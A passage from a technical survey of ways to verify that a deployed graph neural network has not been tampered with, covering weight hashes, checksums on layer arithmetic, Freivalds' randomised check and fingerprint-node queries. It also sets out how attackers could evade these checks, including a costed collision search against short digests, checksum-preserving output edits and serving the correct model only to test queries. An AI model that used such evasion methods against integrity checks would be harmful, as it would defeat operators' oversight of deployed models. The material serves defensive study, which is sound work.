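| ToxCast (toxicity) | 25 | 8 | 80 | 52 |

Crossfire was about 22 percentage points ahead on average, though NeuroPots did better on BACE and Tox21 under the progressive attack. The results also varied widely between datasets, from 18 to 95 percent for Crossfire alone.

Predictions recovered much more often than the exact weights. On the HIV dataset, the injectivity attack lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.50, and Crossfire brought it back to 0.71, although it restored all the weights in only 18 percent of runs. NeuroPots reached 0.68 and RADAR 0.58. RADAR did as well as Crossfire or slightly better on four of the other five datasets, so zeroing whole groups is often good enough if only accuracy matters. An operator who needs the specified weights would have to reload a clean copy after most injectivity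 attacks. Crossfire's final check shows when a reload is necessary, and the repaired network can keep running until then.

Decoys amplify the effect of a flip, so they could make the network more fragile until it is repaired. Kummer and colleagues found no significant increase in vulnerability, but they used a threshold of p < 0.001. Their p-value of 0.005 would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. On BACE, the injectivity attack reduced the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.67 with Crossfire and to 0.73 with RADAR, which leaves the network unmodified before an attack. The decoys probably do cause a small additional loss of accuracy before repair.

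The attackers in these experiments did not try to evade Crossfire. Kummer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might avoid the pruned weights, but they argue that the attacker would then have to settle for less damaging bit flips. The experiments also cover only molecule classification, where each query includes its own graph. Crossfire hashes weight matrices, so a transductive GNN would need another hash of the edges and features it keeps in memory.

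### Changes that escape the hashes

Because Crossfire's row and column hashes are computed from sums, they have a weakness similar to RADAR's. Blake2b cannot reveal a change that leaves the sum the same. Flipping the top bits of all four weights below changes none of the row or column sums:

```
               weights                  row sums     column sums
before   [[ -5,  12], [   7,  -9]]       7, -2          2, 3
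after    [[123,-116], [-121, 119]]       7, -2          2, 3
```

The layer digest would still change, so Crossfire would detect the attack but could not locate the damage. Two flips can be enough if they cancel out within one row. Two column sums then change but no row sum does, so there is no crossing of a changed row and column to repair. One of the two weights has to be negative, because flipping the top bit of a zero or positive weight always lowers it. Pruning makes negative weights rarer, but a large layer will still have many.

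Detection therefore depends on the 4-byte layer digest, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. Kummer and colleagues tested shorter digests by flipping random bits in INT8 matrices. One-byte digests missed between 0.2 and 0.7 percent of the changes, while digests of two or three bytes missed none. These rates are about what chance would predict. Four bytes are plenty for detecting random hardware faults and bit flips by attackers who don't consider the digest when choosing them.

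An attacker who can search for a collision, meaning a different set of weights with the same digest, is much harder to stop. Blake2b is public, the published hash formulas include no secret key, and the attacks already assume that the attacker knows the weights, so the attacker can try out flips on another computer. A layer with 10,000 weights offers about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to flip the top bit of four weights, and by chance about 97,000 of these would leave the digest unchanged. Finding one takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average. One processor core can hash roughly a gigabyte per second with Blake2b, or one such layer every 10 microseconds, so the search would take about twelve hours. The attacker would still have to flip exactly those bits in the running machine, but four flips are well within the range that researchers consider feasible.

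A 32-byte digest would make this search infeasible and add only 28 bytes of storage per layer. Mixing a secret key into the hash would also work, since the attacker could no longer compute the digests.

A bit flip that occurs just after a check can affect every answer until the next check. Li and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit these gaps between periodic checks. RADAR avoids most of the delay in detection by checking weights whenever the processor fetches them from main memory.

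### Reference values and the link to an answer

An attacker who can overwrite the reference hashes can defeat the check without finding a collision. RADAR and HASHTAG keep their reference values in memory on the processor chip and assume the attacker cannot reach it. Kummer and colleagues propose keeping Crossfire's hashes and clean decoy weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of the machine isolated by hardware. The program that compares the values also needs protection. This protection may be a reasonable assumption when the attacker is another customer on a shared cloud machine, but not when the attacker is the provider, who controls the machine.

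A correct digest also describes only the stored bytes. A provider could keep the signed model on disk and hash it whenever a customer asks, while answering queries with a smaller model or last month's graph. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signing each output as well as the weights, with keys that belong to specific deployed models. The customer could then prove which answer the provider sent. However, a provider who controls the key can sign an answer from any model, so the signature would not show that the specified weights and graph produced it. Digests of the weights and the graph also cannot reveal the arithmetic faults described earlier.

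## Checksums on the arithmetic of a graph layer

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) detects the arithmetic faults that digests miss. It calculates a checksum, here the sum of a matrix's entries, in two ways and compares the results. Huang and Abraham introduced it in 1984 for ordinary matrix multiplication, and other researchers later adapted it to neural networks.

### Checking one multiplication

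Take the product X = H W from the toy layer. The columns of H add up to [3,2] and the rows of W add up to [3,4]. Multiplying these lists entry by entry and adding gives 3·3 + 2·4 = 17, which is also the sum of all the entries of X:

```
X = H W = [[1,2], [3,1], [5,5]]
1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 5 + 5 = 17
```

This works for any two matrices. The sum of all entries of X is eᵀXe, where e is a column of ones of the right length. Because matrix products can be grouped in any way, eᵀ(HW)e = (eᵀH)(We). If a fault changes the 3 in X to 19, the entries add up to 33, but the predicted sum is still 17.

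The check takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. If H has n rows and f columns and W has g columns, computing X takes n·f·g multiplications. The predicted sum takes only f multiplications, plus the additions needed to sum the three matrices.

A second, weighted sum, with each entry multiplied by its column number, can locate the error. If the last row of X changes from [5,5] to [5,9], its plain sum is wrong by 4 and its weighted sum by 8. Since 8/4 = 2, the error is in column 2, and subtracting 4 corrects it. *FT-CNN* (Zhao, Di and colleagues, 2020) used such weighted sums to correct errors in image networks, which added 4 to 8 percent to the running time.

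### One check for the whole graph layer

A GCN layer multiplies three matrices, so standard ABFT checks H W first and then S X. The first check needs the column sums of H. From the second layer on, H is the output of the previous layer, so the hardware has to add up its columns during every run. Peltekis and Dimitrakopoulos avoid this in GCN-ABFT by checking only the final product. The sum of all entries of S H W equals the column sums of S, times H, times the row sums of W:

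```
column sums of S      [2,3,2]
row sums of W         [3,4]
H times [3,4]         [3,4,10]
predicted sum         2·3 + 3·4 + 2·10      = 38
actual sum            4 + 3 + 9 + 8 + 8 + 6 = 38
```

If the graph and weights are fixed, an operator can calculate the first two lines once and reuse them. The accelerator appends the row sums to W as an extra column and the column sums to S as an extra row. Multiplying these enlarged matrices as usual then gives [[4,3,7],[9,8,17],[8,6,14],[21,17,38]], with the predicted sum, 38, in the bottom-right corner.

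GCN-ABFT can report an error only at the end of a layer, whereas separate checks could stop the run after the first multiplication. The delay makes little difference in practice, because the first multiplication takes up most of the running time (more than 90 percent on PubMed).

The fused check can also miss an error that separate checks would catch. If a column of S contains only zeros, no node uses the corresponding row of X, so an error in that row disappears in the second multiplication and the layer's output is still correct. Such a miss cannot happen in the toy layer, where the self-loops put a 1 in every column.

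A column whose positive and negative entries cancel would be more dangerous. The graph Laplacian, which some GNNs use in place of S, has each node's degree on the diagonal and −1 for every edge, so each of its columns adds up to zero. Both sums would then be 0 whatever X contained, and a fault in the first multiplication could corrupt the output without changing either.

### What the fault-injection study found

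Peltekis and Dimitrakopoulos tested two-layer GCNs on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and Nell, a larger knowledge graph. In each of 5,000 runs, they flipped one random bit in the result of a multiplication or addition, either in the layer itself or in the checksum. The check reported an error if the two sums differed by more than a chosen threshold. Each cell below gives the percentages of detected faults, false positives and silent faults for GCN-ABFT:

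| Graph | Threshold 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.1 / 3.1 / 0.8 | 96.4 / 3.2 / 0.4 | 96.7 / 3.3 / 0 | 96.7 / 3.3 / 0 |
| CiteSeer | 94.4 / 2.4 / 3.2 | 96.7 / 2.9 / 0.4 | 97.1 / 2.9 / 0 | 97.1 / 2.9 / 0 |
| PubMed | 95.0 / 2.5 / 2.5 | 95.9 / 2.6 / 1.6 | 97.0 / 2.6 / 0.4 | 97.4 / 2.6 / 0 |
| Nell | 95.4 / 1.8 / 2.8 | 96.0 / 1.9 / 2.1 | 97.6 / 2.1 / 0.2 | 97.8 / 2.2 / 0 |

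(The paper prints Cora's first two detection rates the other way round, but only this order makes the percentages add up to 100.)

A false positive here is a fault that corrupts the checksum but not the layer's output. GCN-ABFT had fewer of these than separate checks because it has less checksum arithmetic for a fault to hit. Separate checks had a false positive rate of 3.1 to 4.6 percent at the strictest threshold. With more than one fault injected per run, both methods detected every case.

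Every run contained a fault, so the table doesn't show how often the check would raise an alarm on healthy hardware. False alarms could be a problem at a threshold of 10⁻⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds a number between 1 and 2 by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the final layer for Cora produces about 19,000 numbers. If those numbers are anywhere near the range of 1 to 2, rounding alone could make the two sums differ by more than the threshold.

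The reported damage is also surprisingly large. More than nine in ten faults changed at least one node's class, and the average fault changed the class of 28 percent of the nodes in PubMed and 69 percent in Cora. But one wrong number in a two-layer GCN can only affect nodes within two edges, usually a small part of Cora, and flipping any of the 17 lowest bits of a 32-bit floating-point number changes its value by less than 1 percent. The paper does not explain how single flips did so much damage. If the injected faults were unusually large, they would also have been unusually easy to detect.

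On average, GCN-ABFT needs about 21 percent fewer checking operations than separate checks, but checking is a small part of the work, so the total number of operations falls by only 1.3 to 3.7 percent. The operation counts in the paper imply that GCN-ABFT adds about 16 percent more operations on Cora and 3 percent on Nell compared with running the GCN unprotected.

Besides memory faults, the experiments left out errors in the indices of the sparse matrices. A sparse format stores only the nonzero entries and their positions. If the accelerator misreads a position in H, it may use [1,2] as node 3's features instead of [2,1]. The output becomes [[4,3],[11,7],[10,5]], whose entries add up to 40. The predicted sum is also 40, because it is computed from the same wrong features.

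Errors in S or W are easier to notice if the stored sums come from the correct matrices. If the edge between nodes 2 and 3 is missing, the toy output adds up to 24, while the stored sums still give 38. But if the operator recalculated the column sums from the damaged graph, both calculations would give 24.

### Rounding and real hardware faults

The two routes add numbers in a different order, so a floating-point check always needs some tolerance. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes the trade-off between ignoring rounding noise and catching real errors, and adapts the tolerance to the data.

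A common formula sets the tolerance in proportion to K·u, where K is how many products the hardware adds for each output entry and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. The formula is valid only if K·u is at most 0.01. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) calculated that for K = 4,096, K·u is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning.

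In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured the rounding error in about 80 million row sums from fault-free bfloat16 multiplications and used it to set a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. With this threshold, the check detected 304 of 400 flips of a single exponent bit, but none of 600 samples with flips in the three lowest bits.

An earlier version of Khosla's check compared a single total for the whole matrix and missed every sign and mantissa flip in 1,800 samples. Comparing each row separately caught 155 of 200 single sign flips. GCN-ABFT also compares only totals, so checking the row sums [7,17,14] in the enlarged output would probably make it more sensitive.

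Checksums did much worse on hardware that was actually faulty. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silently producing wrong results. They trained a language model on these machines in 32-bit arithmetic, with a checksum on every linear layer. The checksums flagged errors frequently on only one machine. The researchers suggest that most errors were too small to exceed the tolerance, that the checks slowed the hardware enough to reduce the faults, or that the faults occurred outside matrix multiplication.

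*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation. They flipped bits inside a GPU while it was still adding up an entry, and the resulting error was often only 2 to 9 percent of a typical entry. Neither experiment used a GNN, but both suggest that a detection rate of 97 percent for simulated flips may not carry over to real faults.

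Some faults leave a checksum with no values to add up. In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,442,840 bit flips in a GNN circuit that selects collision data at the Belle II particle physics experiment. They looked for stalled circuits, timeouts and output packets that the next system could not read. Nearly every run on the full design failed, partly because they injected flips far more often than radiation would.

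A checksum cannot detect a stalled circuit. Sotiropoulos and colleagues propose monitoring the connections between stages and reporting a stall when one has been inactive for more than 2 microseconds. This reduced the average time to detect a failure in the full design from 110 to 44 microseconds. The study did not measure wrong numerical results, so it complements the GCN-ABFT experiments.

### Why a dishonest provider can pass

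A random fault is unlikely to leave the sum unchanged, but a person can easily alter the output without changing the sum. If a dishonest provider swaps node 1's scores in the toy output from [4,3] to [3,4], the node moves from class 1 to class 2, and the total is still 38.

Row sums would not reveal this swap, since 4 + 3 = 3 + 4. Column sums would, but the provider can restore them by also changing node 3's scores from [8,6] to [9,5]. Every row and column sum is then correct, and node 3 keeps its class.

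This is the same rectangle pattern that Crossfire's row and column hashes failed to detect. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) reports that a checksum method called TR-ABFT detected none of 80 such patterns. Weighting entries by position detects the rectangle, but an attacker who knows the weights can construct another pattern that cancels out.

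### Freivalds' check

Freivalds published a check in 1977 that an attacker cannot prepare for. The verifier multiplies both sides of the equation by a secret random vector r and compares Y r with S(H(W r)), where Y is the output that the prover returned. The brackets matter, because working from right to left means that the verifier never has to multiply two matrices. With r = (2,5):

```
W r                     [12, 11]
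H(W r)                  [12, 11, 35]
S(H(W r))               [23, 58, 46]
honest output times r   [23, 58, 46]
swapped row times r     3·2 + 4·5 = 26
```

The swapped row gives 26 instead of 23, so the verifier rejects the output. The swap would pass only if the two numbers in r were equal, as they are in an ordinary row checksum, which uses r = (1,1).

The verifier must keep r secret, because a provider who knew that r was (2,5) could return [−1,5] for node 1, which also gives 23 but puts the node in class 2. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) states two conditions for using the check safely. The prover has to fix the output before the verifier draws r, and the verifier has to tie the input matrices to recorded digests. Without the digests, the prover could pass the check with one set of matrices and use another afterwards.

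### The probability of missing an error

The usual guarantee applies to a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime p, where addition and multiplication are exact. Let D be the difference between the returned output and the correct one. If the output is wrong, D has a row d with some nonzero entry dⱼ. The error can pass only if

```
d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + ... + d_g r_g = 0   (mod p)
```

Once the verifier has drawn all the numbers in r except rⱼ, exactly one of the p possible values of rⱼ satisfies this equation. A wrong output therefore passes with probability at most 1/p. With k independent random vectors, the probability is at most 1/pᵏ. A correct output always passes.

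In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) applied this check to image networks with p = 2²⁴ − 3, so a wrong result would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of passing. They converted weights and inputs to integers by multiplying them by 2⁸ and rounding, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5 percent.

This prime would be too small for a whole GCN layer with degree scaling. S would then also contain fractions, so an output of 1 would be represented by 2⁸ · 2⁸ · 2⁸ = 2²⁴, which is already larger than p. The verifier would need to use a larger prime or check the two multiplications separately. Napolean and colleagues use primes close to 2⁶¹ in their error-checking program SProbe.

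The randomness is hard to avoid. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) reports that nobody had found a deterministic check of comparable speed for general matrices.

Recalculating only a few nodes saves time but can easily miss an isolated error. A verifier who checks 100 random nodes in Cora would miss a single altered node 96 percent of the time. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, make the same point about random vectors that consist mostly of zeros. They apply an error-correcting code, which spreads a single error over many entries before the verifier samples a few of them.

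### What the check costs on a graph

Let the graph have n nodes and E edges, so that S has 2E + n nonzero entries, including the self-loops. Each node has f input features and g output features. Counting multiplications (or additions, where an entry of S is 1), the costs are:

| Step | Computing the layer | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Features and weights | n·f·g | f·g + n·f |
| Adding up neighbours | (2E + n)·g | 2E + n |
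| Output times r | none | n·g |

On Cora, a layer with 16 output features takes about 62 million operations and its check takes about 4 million. Cora's features are mostly zeros, so an efficient program would need fewer operations for both.

The saving depends almost entirely on g, because the check replaces g columns with one. It is therefore much larger for a wide hidden layer than for a final layer with two classes. If g is 1, the check takes as much work as the layer itself. Merbaum and colleagues note the same limitation for multiplying a matrix by a single vector.

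On a GPU, the time spent reading data also matters. For INT8 matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the SProbe check took three times as long as the multiplication. It took 49 percent as long at 16,384 and 11 percent as long at 65,536. GNN weight matrices are often narrow, so the check may take relatively long for them.

A verifier can calculate W r once and reuse it, as long as r stays secret. Tramèr and Boneh show that the chance of missing an error grows at most in proportion to the number of checks. With their prime, that chance would be at most about 1 in 17,000 over 1,000 checks.

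If the graph is also fixed, adding a second secret vector u lets the verifier use GCN-ABFT's sum as a check against an adversary. The verifier calculates uᵀS and W r in advance, then compares (uᵀS)H(W r) with uᵀY r. With u = (1,3,2), both sides equal 289 for the honest toy output, but swapping node 1's scores changes uᵀY r to 292. A wrong output passes only if D r is zero, or if D r is nonzero but uᵀD r is zero, so the probability is at most 2/p. The verifier no longer has to process the edges for each check, which would help most on dense graphs.

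### Who can run it, and what it leaves out

The verifier needs S, H and W, so the check suits a model's owner who rents computing power, but not a customer who sends only a node's identifier. In Slalom, the verifier is a TEE on the server. The TEE passes the large multiplications to an untrusted GPU and checks the results. This method was 6 to 20 times as fast as running the image networks entirely inside the TEE.

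Only someone who knows that r was secret when the prover fixed the output has reason to trust the result. *Prover efficient public verification of dense or sparse/structured matrix-vector multiplication* (Dumas and Zucca, 2017) adds cryptographic operations that let anyone verify a product, including one with a sparse matrix, while increasing the server's work by a small constant factor. Cryptographic proofs of whole networks often use a related protocol called sum-check.

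Both GCN-ABFT and Freivalds' check work only if the layer is linear up to the activation function. ReLU is not linear, so the verifier has to apply it to each checked output before checking the next layer. This takes only one comparison per entry, but the prover has to send every intermediate output. For a graph of 194 million users with 128 features per node, one layer's output would take about 99 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers.

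Some GNNs take the maximum over neighbours instead of the sum, which breaks the identity behind both checks. If two neighbours have features [5,0] and [0,5], the maximum in each column is 5, and the two maxima add up to 10. Adding each neighbour's features first and then taking the maximum gives 5. A verifier could recalculate the maxima, but that takes as many comparisons as the original aggregation.

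A GAT uses attention to calculate the entries of S from the node features, so the column sums of S change with every input. The checks can confirm the multiplication that uses these entries, but the verifier has to recalculate the entries. Some GPU programs for language models combine the attention steps and never store the attention matrix. Napolean and colleagues exclude these programs because they leave no matrix to check. A GNN program that combined the steps in the same way would have the same limitation.

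Neither check can show that the specified inputs were used. If the provider supplies last month's graph and the verifier uses it too, the multiplication is correct and both checks pass. The verifier therefore has to first compare the graph, features and weights with trusted digests.

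## Testing a deployed model with chosen queries

A verifier who cannot hash the weights file or add up the numbers inside a layer can still test the deployed model by sending it queries. The verifier records the correct model's answers to a few queries before deployment, then sends the same queries later and compares the answers. The verifier needs queries whose answers are likely to change when the weights change a little, because most answers to ordinary queries stay the same.

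### Sensitive samples for image networks

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, developed such queries for image networks and called them sensitive samples. Suppose a network with weights W gives the outputs f(W, x) for an image x. If someone changes the weights slightly, each output changes by roughly its derivative with respect to the weights, multiplied by the change. The verifier doesn't know the change in advance, so the method looks for an image that makes the derivatives large overall:

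```
maximise over x:  the sum of (∂fᵢ/∂wⱼ)² over all outputs i and weights j
```

The search starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels step by step. It stops before the image looks noticeably different, so that an attacker cannot pick out the test queries. In their experiments, He and colleagues counted only the last layer's weights.

Testing with a single image can still miss a change. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 for that image, the weights that multiply its output have no effect on the model's answer. He and colleagues therefore generated 100 sensitive samples and chose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. They first picked the sample that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly added the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

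To test the method, He and colleagues used a face-recognition network with a trojan, a hidden change that makes the network misidentify any image containing a chosen trigger. When the network returned only its most likely class, one sensitive sample detected the trojan 94.1 percent of the time and three always did. Compression was harder to detect. After they reduced an image network's weights from 32 bits to 8, one sample revealed the change only half the time, and they needed six to reach 99.5 percent. If the network returned its top three classes, one sample always revealed the change.

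### Why neuron activation is a poor guide for GNNs

Wu and colleagues presented a version for GNNs at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They kept sensitive queries but stopped selecting them by neuron activation. In the face-recognition network, He and colleagues had 4,096 neurons to cover, and ten samples activated 80.5 percent of them. The GNNs that Wu and colleagues tested have two layers and 16 hidden units. Two or three nodes activate most of these units, so few are left to cover and further picks are close to random. An active neuron also shows only that a weight can affect the scores, not that changing the weight is likely to move the node to another class.

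Wu and colleagues call the nodes used as test queries fingerprint nodes. They combine the two settings with full (F) or limited (L) knowledge of the model, which gives four kinds of verifier:

| Verifier | Knowledge of the model | Graph available | Query | How the verifier finds fingerprint nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive-F | Weights and gradients | Part of the real graph | Node identifier | Gradient score |
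| Transductive-L | Embeddings and class probabilities | Part of the real graph | Node identifier | Confidence score |
| Inductive-F | Weights and gradients | Substitute graph | Node identifier and graph | Gradient score, then changes to the graph |
| Inductive-L | Embeddings and class probabilities | Substitute graph | Node identifier and graph | Confidence score, then changes to the graph |

All four follow the same procedure. In the offline phase, before deployment, the verifier chooses fingerprint nodes and records the class that the correct model gives each one. In the online phase, the verifier queries the deployed model on these nodes, as any other customer would, and compares its answers with the recorded classes. If any answer differs, the model fails the check. The server needs no extra software, and the verifier's program for the inductive setting is only about 170 to 220 lines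 long.

The test is meant to detect bit-flip attacks and the replacement of the stored model with a poisoned one. A signature would also reveal a replaced file, but only to someone who can check the file the server loads.

### The two scores on the toy layer

The confidence score is 1 minus the probability of the predicted class. A node with a high score is close to the border between two classes, so a small change in the weights may push it across. The gradient score measures how strongly the weights affect the node's prediction. Wu and colleagues calculate the model's loss L for the node, treating the predicted class as correct, and add up the absolute values of its derivatives with respect to every weight:

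```
confidence score = 1 − p(predicted class)
gradient score   = sum of |∂L/∂wⱼ| over all weights j
```

For the toy layer, with the usual loss L = −log p(predicted class), the scores are:

```
                     node 1    node 2    node 3
row of S H           [1,1]     [3,2]     [2,2]
output               [4,3]     [9,8]     [8,6]
confidence score     0.269     0.269     0.119
gradient score       1.08      2.69      0.95
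```

Nodes 1 and 2 have the same confidence score because each node's two class scores differ by 1. Their gradient scores differ because each derivative is a number from the node's row of S H multiplied by an error in the probabilities, and node 1's row contains smaller numbers. The same change to a weight therefore changes node 1's class scores less. For node 2, both errors are 0.269 in size, so the sizes of the four derivatives add up to (3 + 3 + 2 + 2) · 0.269 = 2.69.

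Suppose someone raises the upper-right weight from 2 to 2.5. The output becomes [[4,3.5],[9,9.5],[8,7]], and only node 2 changes class. A verifier using the gradient score would have selected node 2, whereas one using the confidence score might have selected node 1 and missed the change.

If the weight rises only to 2.3, no node changes class. A transductive verifier who sees only classes cannot detect this change, no matter how many nodes they query. Passing the test therefore shows that the model gives the right classes for the queried nodes, not that its weights are correct.

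Wu and colleagues assume that the service returns only a class. They argue that verification would be easy if it returned probabilities, since the verifier could compare them with recorded values after a single query. That is reasonable for random faults, but an attacker who knows the fingerprint node can plan around it:

```
W     = [[5,2], [-3,1]]
S H W = [[2,3], [9,8], [4,6]]
```

These weights leave node 2's scores unchanged but move both other nodes to class 2. The attacker added 4 to the upper-left weight and subtracted 6 from the one below, and for node 2 these changes cancel out (3·4 − 2·6 = 0). Real GNNs have far more weights, so an attacker could usually find changes that preserve the scores of several known nodes.

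### Changing the graph in an inductive query

An inductive verifier can improve a good fingerprint node by editing the graph. Wu and colleagues start with the substitute graph and choose fingerprint nodes by score. Their program then estimates how much each possible change to a feature or edge would raise the total score, and tries the most promising changes first. After each change, it checks the nodes up to two edges away and discards the change if any of them has changed class. The search ends when the program reaches its limit on changes or the score starts to fall.

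In the toy graph, adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 gives all three nodes the scores [9,8]. No node changes class, but the gradient score rises from 1.08 to 2.69 for node 1 and from 0.95 to 2.69 for node 3.

A verifier with limited knowledge uses the same search to push fingerprint nodes towards the border between classes. The method resembles an adversarial attack, except that it stops before the prediction changes. For example, raising node 1's first feature from 1 to 1.9 changes the toy output to [[4.9,4.8],[9.9,9.8],[8,6]]. All three nodes stay in class 1, but nodes 1 and 2 are now very close to the border. Increasing the upper-right weight from 2 to 2.03 now moves node 2 to class 2, whereas before it took an increase of more than 0.33.

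The search has fewer options on a graph such as Cora, where each feature records only whether a word appears in a paper. Searching also takes longer than scoring existing nodes. On an ordinary processor, finding one fingerprint node with full knowledge took 4 seconds on Cora in the transductive setting and 23 in the inductive setting. On PubMed, it took 78 and 733 seconds. Computing the confidence score took less than a ten-thousandth of a second per existing node.

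### Detection with a single query

Wu and colleagues tested GCNs with two layers and 16 hidden units on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and Polblogs, a graph of links between 1,490 political blogs. They simulated five attacks. Three flip the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number in the model: a randomly chosen parameter, a bias in the first layer, or a bias in the last layer. A bias is a number that the layer adds to every node's result. The other two attacks replace the model with one trained on an altered graph, where either the attacker adds edges at random or an algorithm called Mettack chooses damaging changes.

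The next table shows the percentage of attacks detected in the transductive setting with a single query. Each cell gives the results for a random node, the gradient score and the confidence score:

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip, random parameter | 3 / 71 / 98 | 5 / 59 / 29 | 46 / 58 / 76 | 56 / 81 / 56 |
| Bit flip, first-layer bias | 95 / 96 / 81 | 73 / 43 / 43 | 37 / 43 / 94 | 57 / 79 / 92 |
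| Bit flip, last-layer bias | 38 / 50 / 100 | 49 / 53 / 13 | 98 / 100 / 100 | 77 / 100 / 95 |
| Replaced model, random edges | 34 / 65 / 35 | 41 / 41 / 82 | 58 / 76 / 76 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Replaced model, Mettack | 35 / 59 / 60 | 17 / 35 / 24 | 4 / 18 / 12 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

The gradient score did at least as well as random choice in 19 of the 20 cases. The exception was the attack on first-layer biases on CiteSeer, where its detection rate was 43 percent, compared with 73 percent for random choice. Mettack on Polblogs was the hardest attack to detect, with a detection rate of 17.6 percent.

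An auditor who sees only the model's probabilities is not much worse off than one who also knows its weights. The gradient score, which needs the weights, did better than the confidence score in eight cases, worse in seven and the same in five. Wu and colleagues consider the gradient score more stable, and its worst results are slightly better.

Selecting queries by neuron activation gave uneven results. On Cora, it detected at most 0.2 percent of replaced models, far fewer than random choice. On CiteSeer, it beat the gradient score on two attacks, detecting 84 percent of the flips in first-layer biases and 74 percent of the models trained with random edges. Wu and colleagues attribute this to CiteSeer's roughly 3,700 features per node, more than twice as many as in any of the other graphs.

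The detection rates are less precise than they look. All the gradient score's rates for replaced models are multiples of 1/17, so each may come from only 17 trials. If so, the 17.6 percent for Mettack on Polblogs is three detections out of 17, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 43 percent. The random-choice baseline also varies between comparisons, even though it does not depend on what the verifier knows. For first-layer biases on Polblogs, the paper reports a baseline rate of 36.6 percent in the comparison with the gradient score and 60 percent in the comparison with the confidence score.

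In the inductive setting with full knowledge, one query detected every replaced model on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, though querying with an unmodified graph already detected more than 99 percent on CiteSeer and PubMed. Changing the graph helped most with random bit flips, raising detection from 3 to 67 percent on Cora and from 5 to 94 percent on CiteSeer. Detection of Mettack on Polblogs remained at 17.6 percent. For flips in last-layer biases on Cora, an adapted version of sensitive samples detected 57 percent, compared with 38 percent for the new method.

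### Using several queries

Most attacks took fewer than ten queries to detect reliably. Wu and colleagues describe their method as two to four times as efficient as the baselines, measured by the number of queries needed to detect every attack. In the transductive setting with full knowledge, the gradient score needed at most half as many queries as random choice in ten of the 20 cases and the same number in four.

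Extra queries help most if the fingerprint nodes fail independently, which is doubtful. When a flip makes a bias in the last layer enormous, every node gets the class of that bias if it is positive, and no node does if it is negative. Whether a fingerprint node detects the flip then depends on its original class, not on how close it was to the border. If all the fingerprint nodes come from one class, they may all miss the same attack. This could be why, on attacks against biases, choosing nodes at random sometimes worked better than choosing them by score. Choosing fingerprint nodes from several classes would be a simple precaution, but the scores do not require it.

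*GraphIP-Bench* re-implements the method as an ownership test, which provides some independent evidence about detecting model replacement. It reports that on Cora, a copy trained on the original GNN's answers gave the same answer as the original on 87.5 percent of ordinary nodes but only 65.6 percent of fingerprint nodes. If the queries were independent, five fingerprint nodes would expose this copy 88 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for five ordinary nodes. The advantage was much smaller on Computers, a graph of products, where average agreement across twelve ways of copying the model was about 51 percent on ordinary nodes and 48 percent on fingerprint nodes.

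### Small changes and false alarms

Wu and colleagues ran each bit-flip attack 400 times and counted only the attacks that reduced accuracy by more than 5 percent. The table therefore shows only how well the test detects flips that do this much harm. It may exclude a flip that moves a few important nodes to the wrong class.

The rule also makes the random-query baseline hard to explain. If accuracy falls by five percentage points, at least 5 percent of the nodes must have changed class, so a random query should detect the attack at least 5 percent of the time. For random parameters, the paper reports lower detection rates, 3.1 percent on Cora and 4.7 percent on CiteSeer, possibly because the accuracy figures and the random queries cover different nodes.

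The gradient score comes from an approximation that holds only for small changes to the weights, but the simulated bit flips produce enormous ones. The score's success on these flips is therefore somewhat surprising, and it provides little evidence about the subtle changes the score was designed to detect. The experiments do not include the compression that He and colleagues tested on image networks, although a provider might well try it to save money. The bit flips are also less selective than those in later attacks such as Kazemi Abharian's, which uses gradients to choose the weights.

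False alarms could be a bigger problem for GNNs than for image networks. He et al. expect none, because their networks always give the same answer to the same image. But two honest runs of a GNN can differ, and both scores favour nodes close to a border, which are the most at risk. A verifier could run the correct model many times before deployment and discard any fingerprint node whose class varies, but this would remove some of the most sensitive nodes.

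The verifier also needs new fingerprints after every honest update to the model or, in the transductive setting, to the stored graph. Tampering with the stored graph can still go unnoticed. In the toy graph, for example, node 2 is the best node for detecting changed weights, but it keeps its class when the edge between nodes 2 and 3 is missing. Wu and colleagues leave such attacks to other defences.

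### Attackers who recognise the test

An attacker who controls the server can keep a copy of the correct model, use it to answer queries that look like tests, and send all other queries to the altered model. In the transductive setting with a fixed graph, this takes little computation because the attacker can run the correct model once and store its answers. An attacker who only flips bits in memory cannot filter queries this way.

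If the verifier always queries the nodes with the highest scores, an attacker can calculate the same scores and keep a list of those nodes to answer honestly. Wu and colleagues call such an attacker adaptive. To counter it, they have the verifier draw candidate nodes at random and then pick the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose the graph has N nodes, the attacker's list contains m_A of them, and the verifier uses m_V fingerprint nodes. The attacker escapes detection for certain only if every fingerprint node is on the list. Wu and colleagues estimate the probability of this as

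```
(m_A / N)^m_V
```

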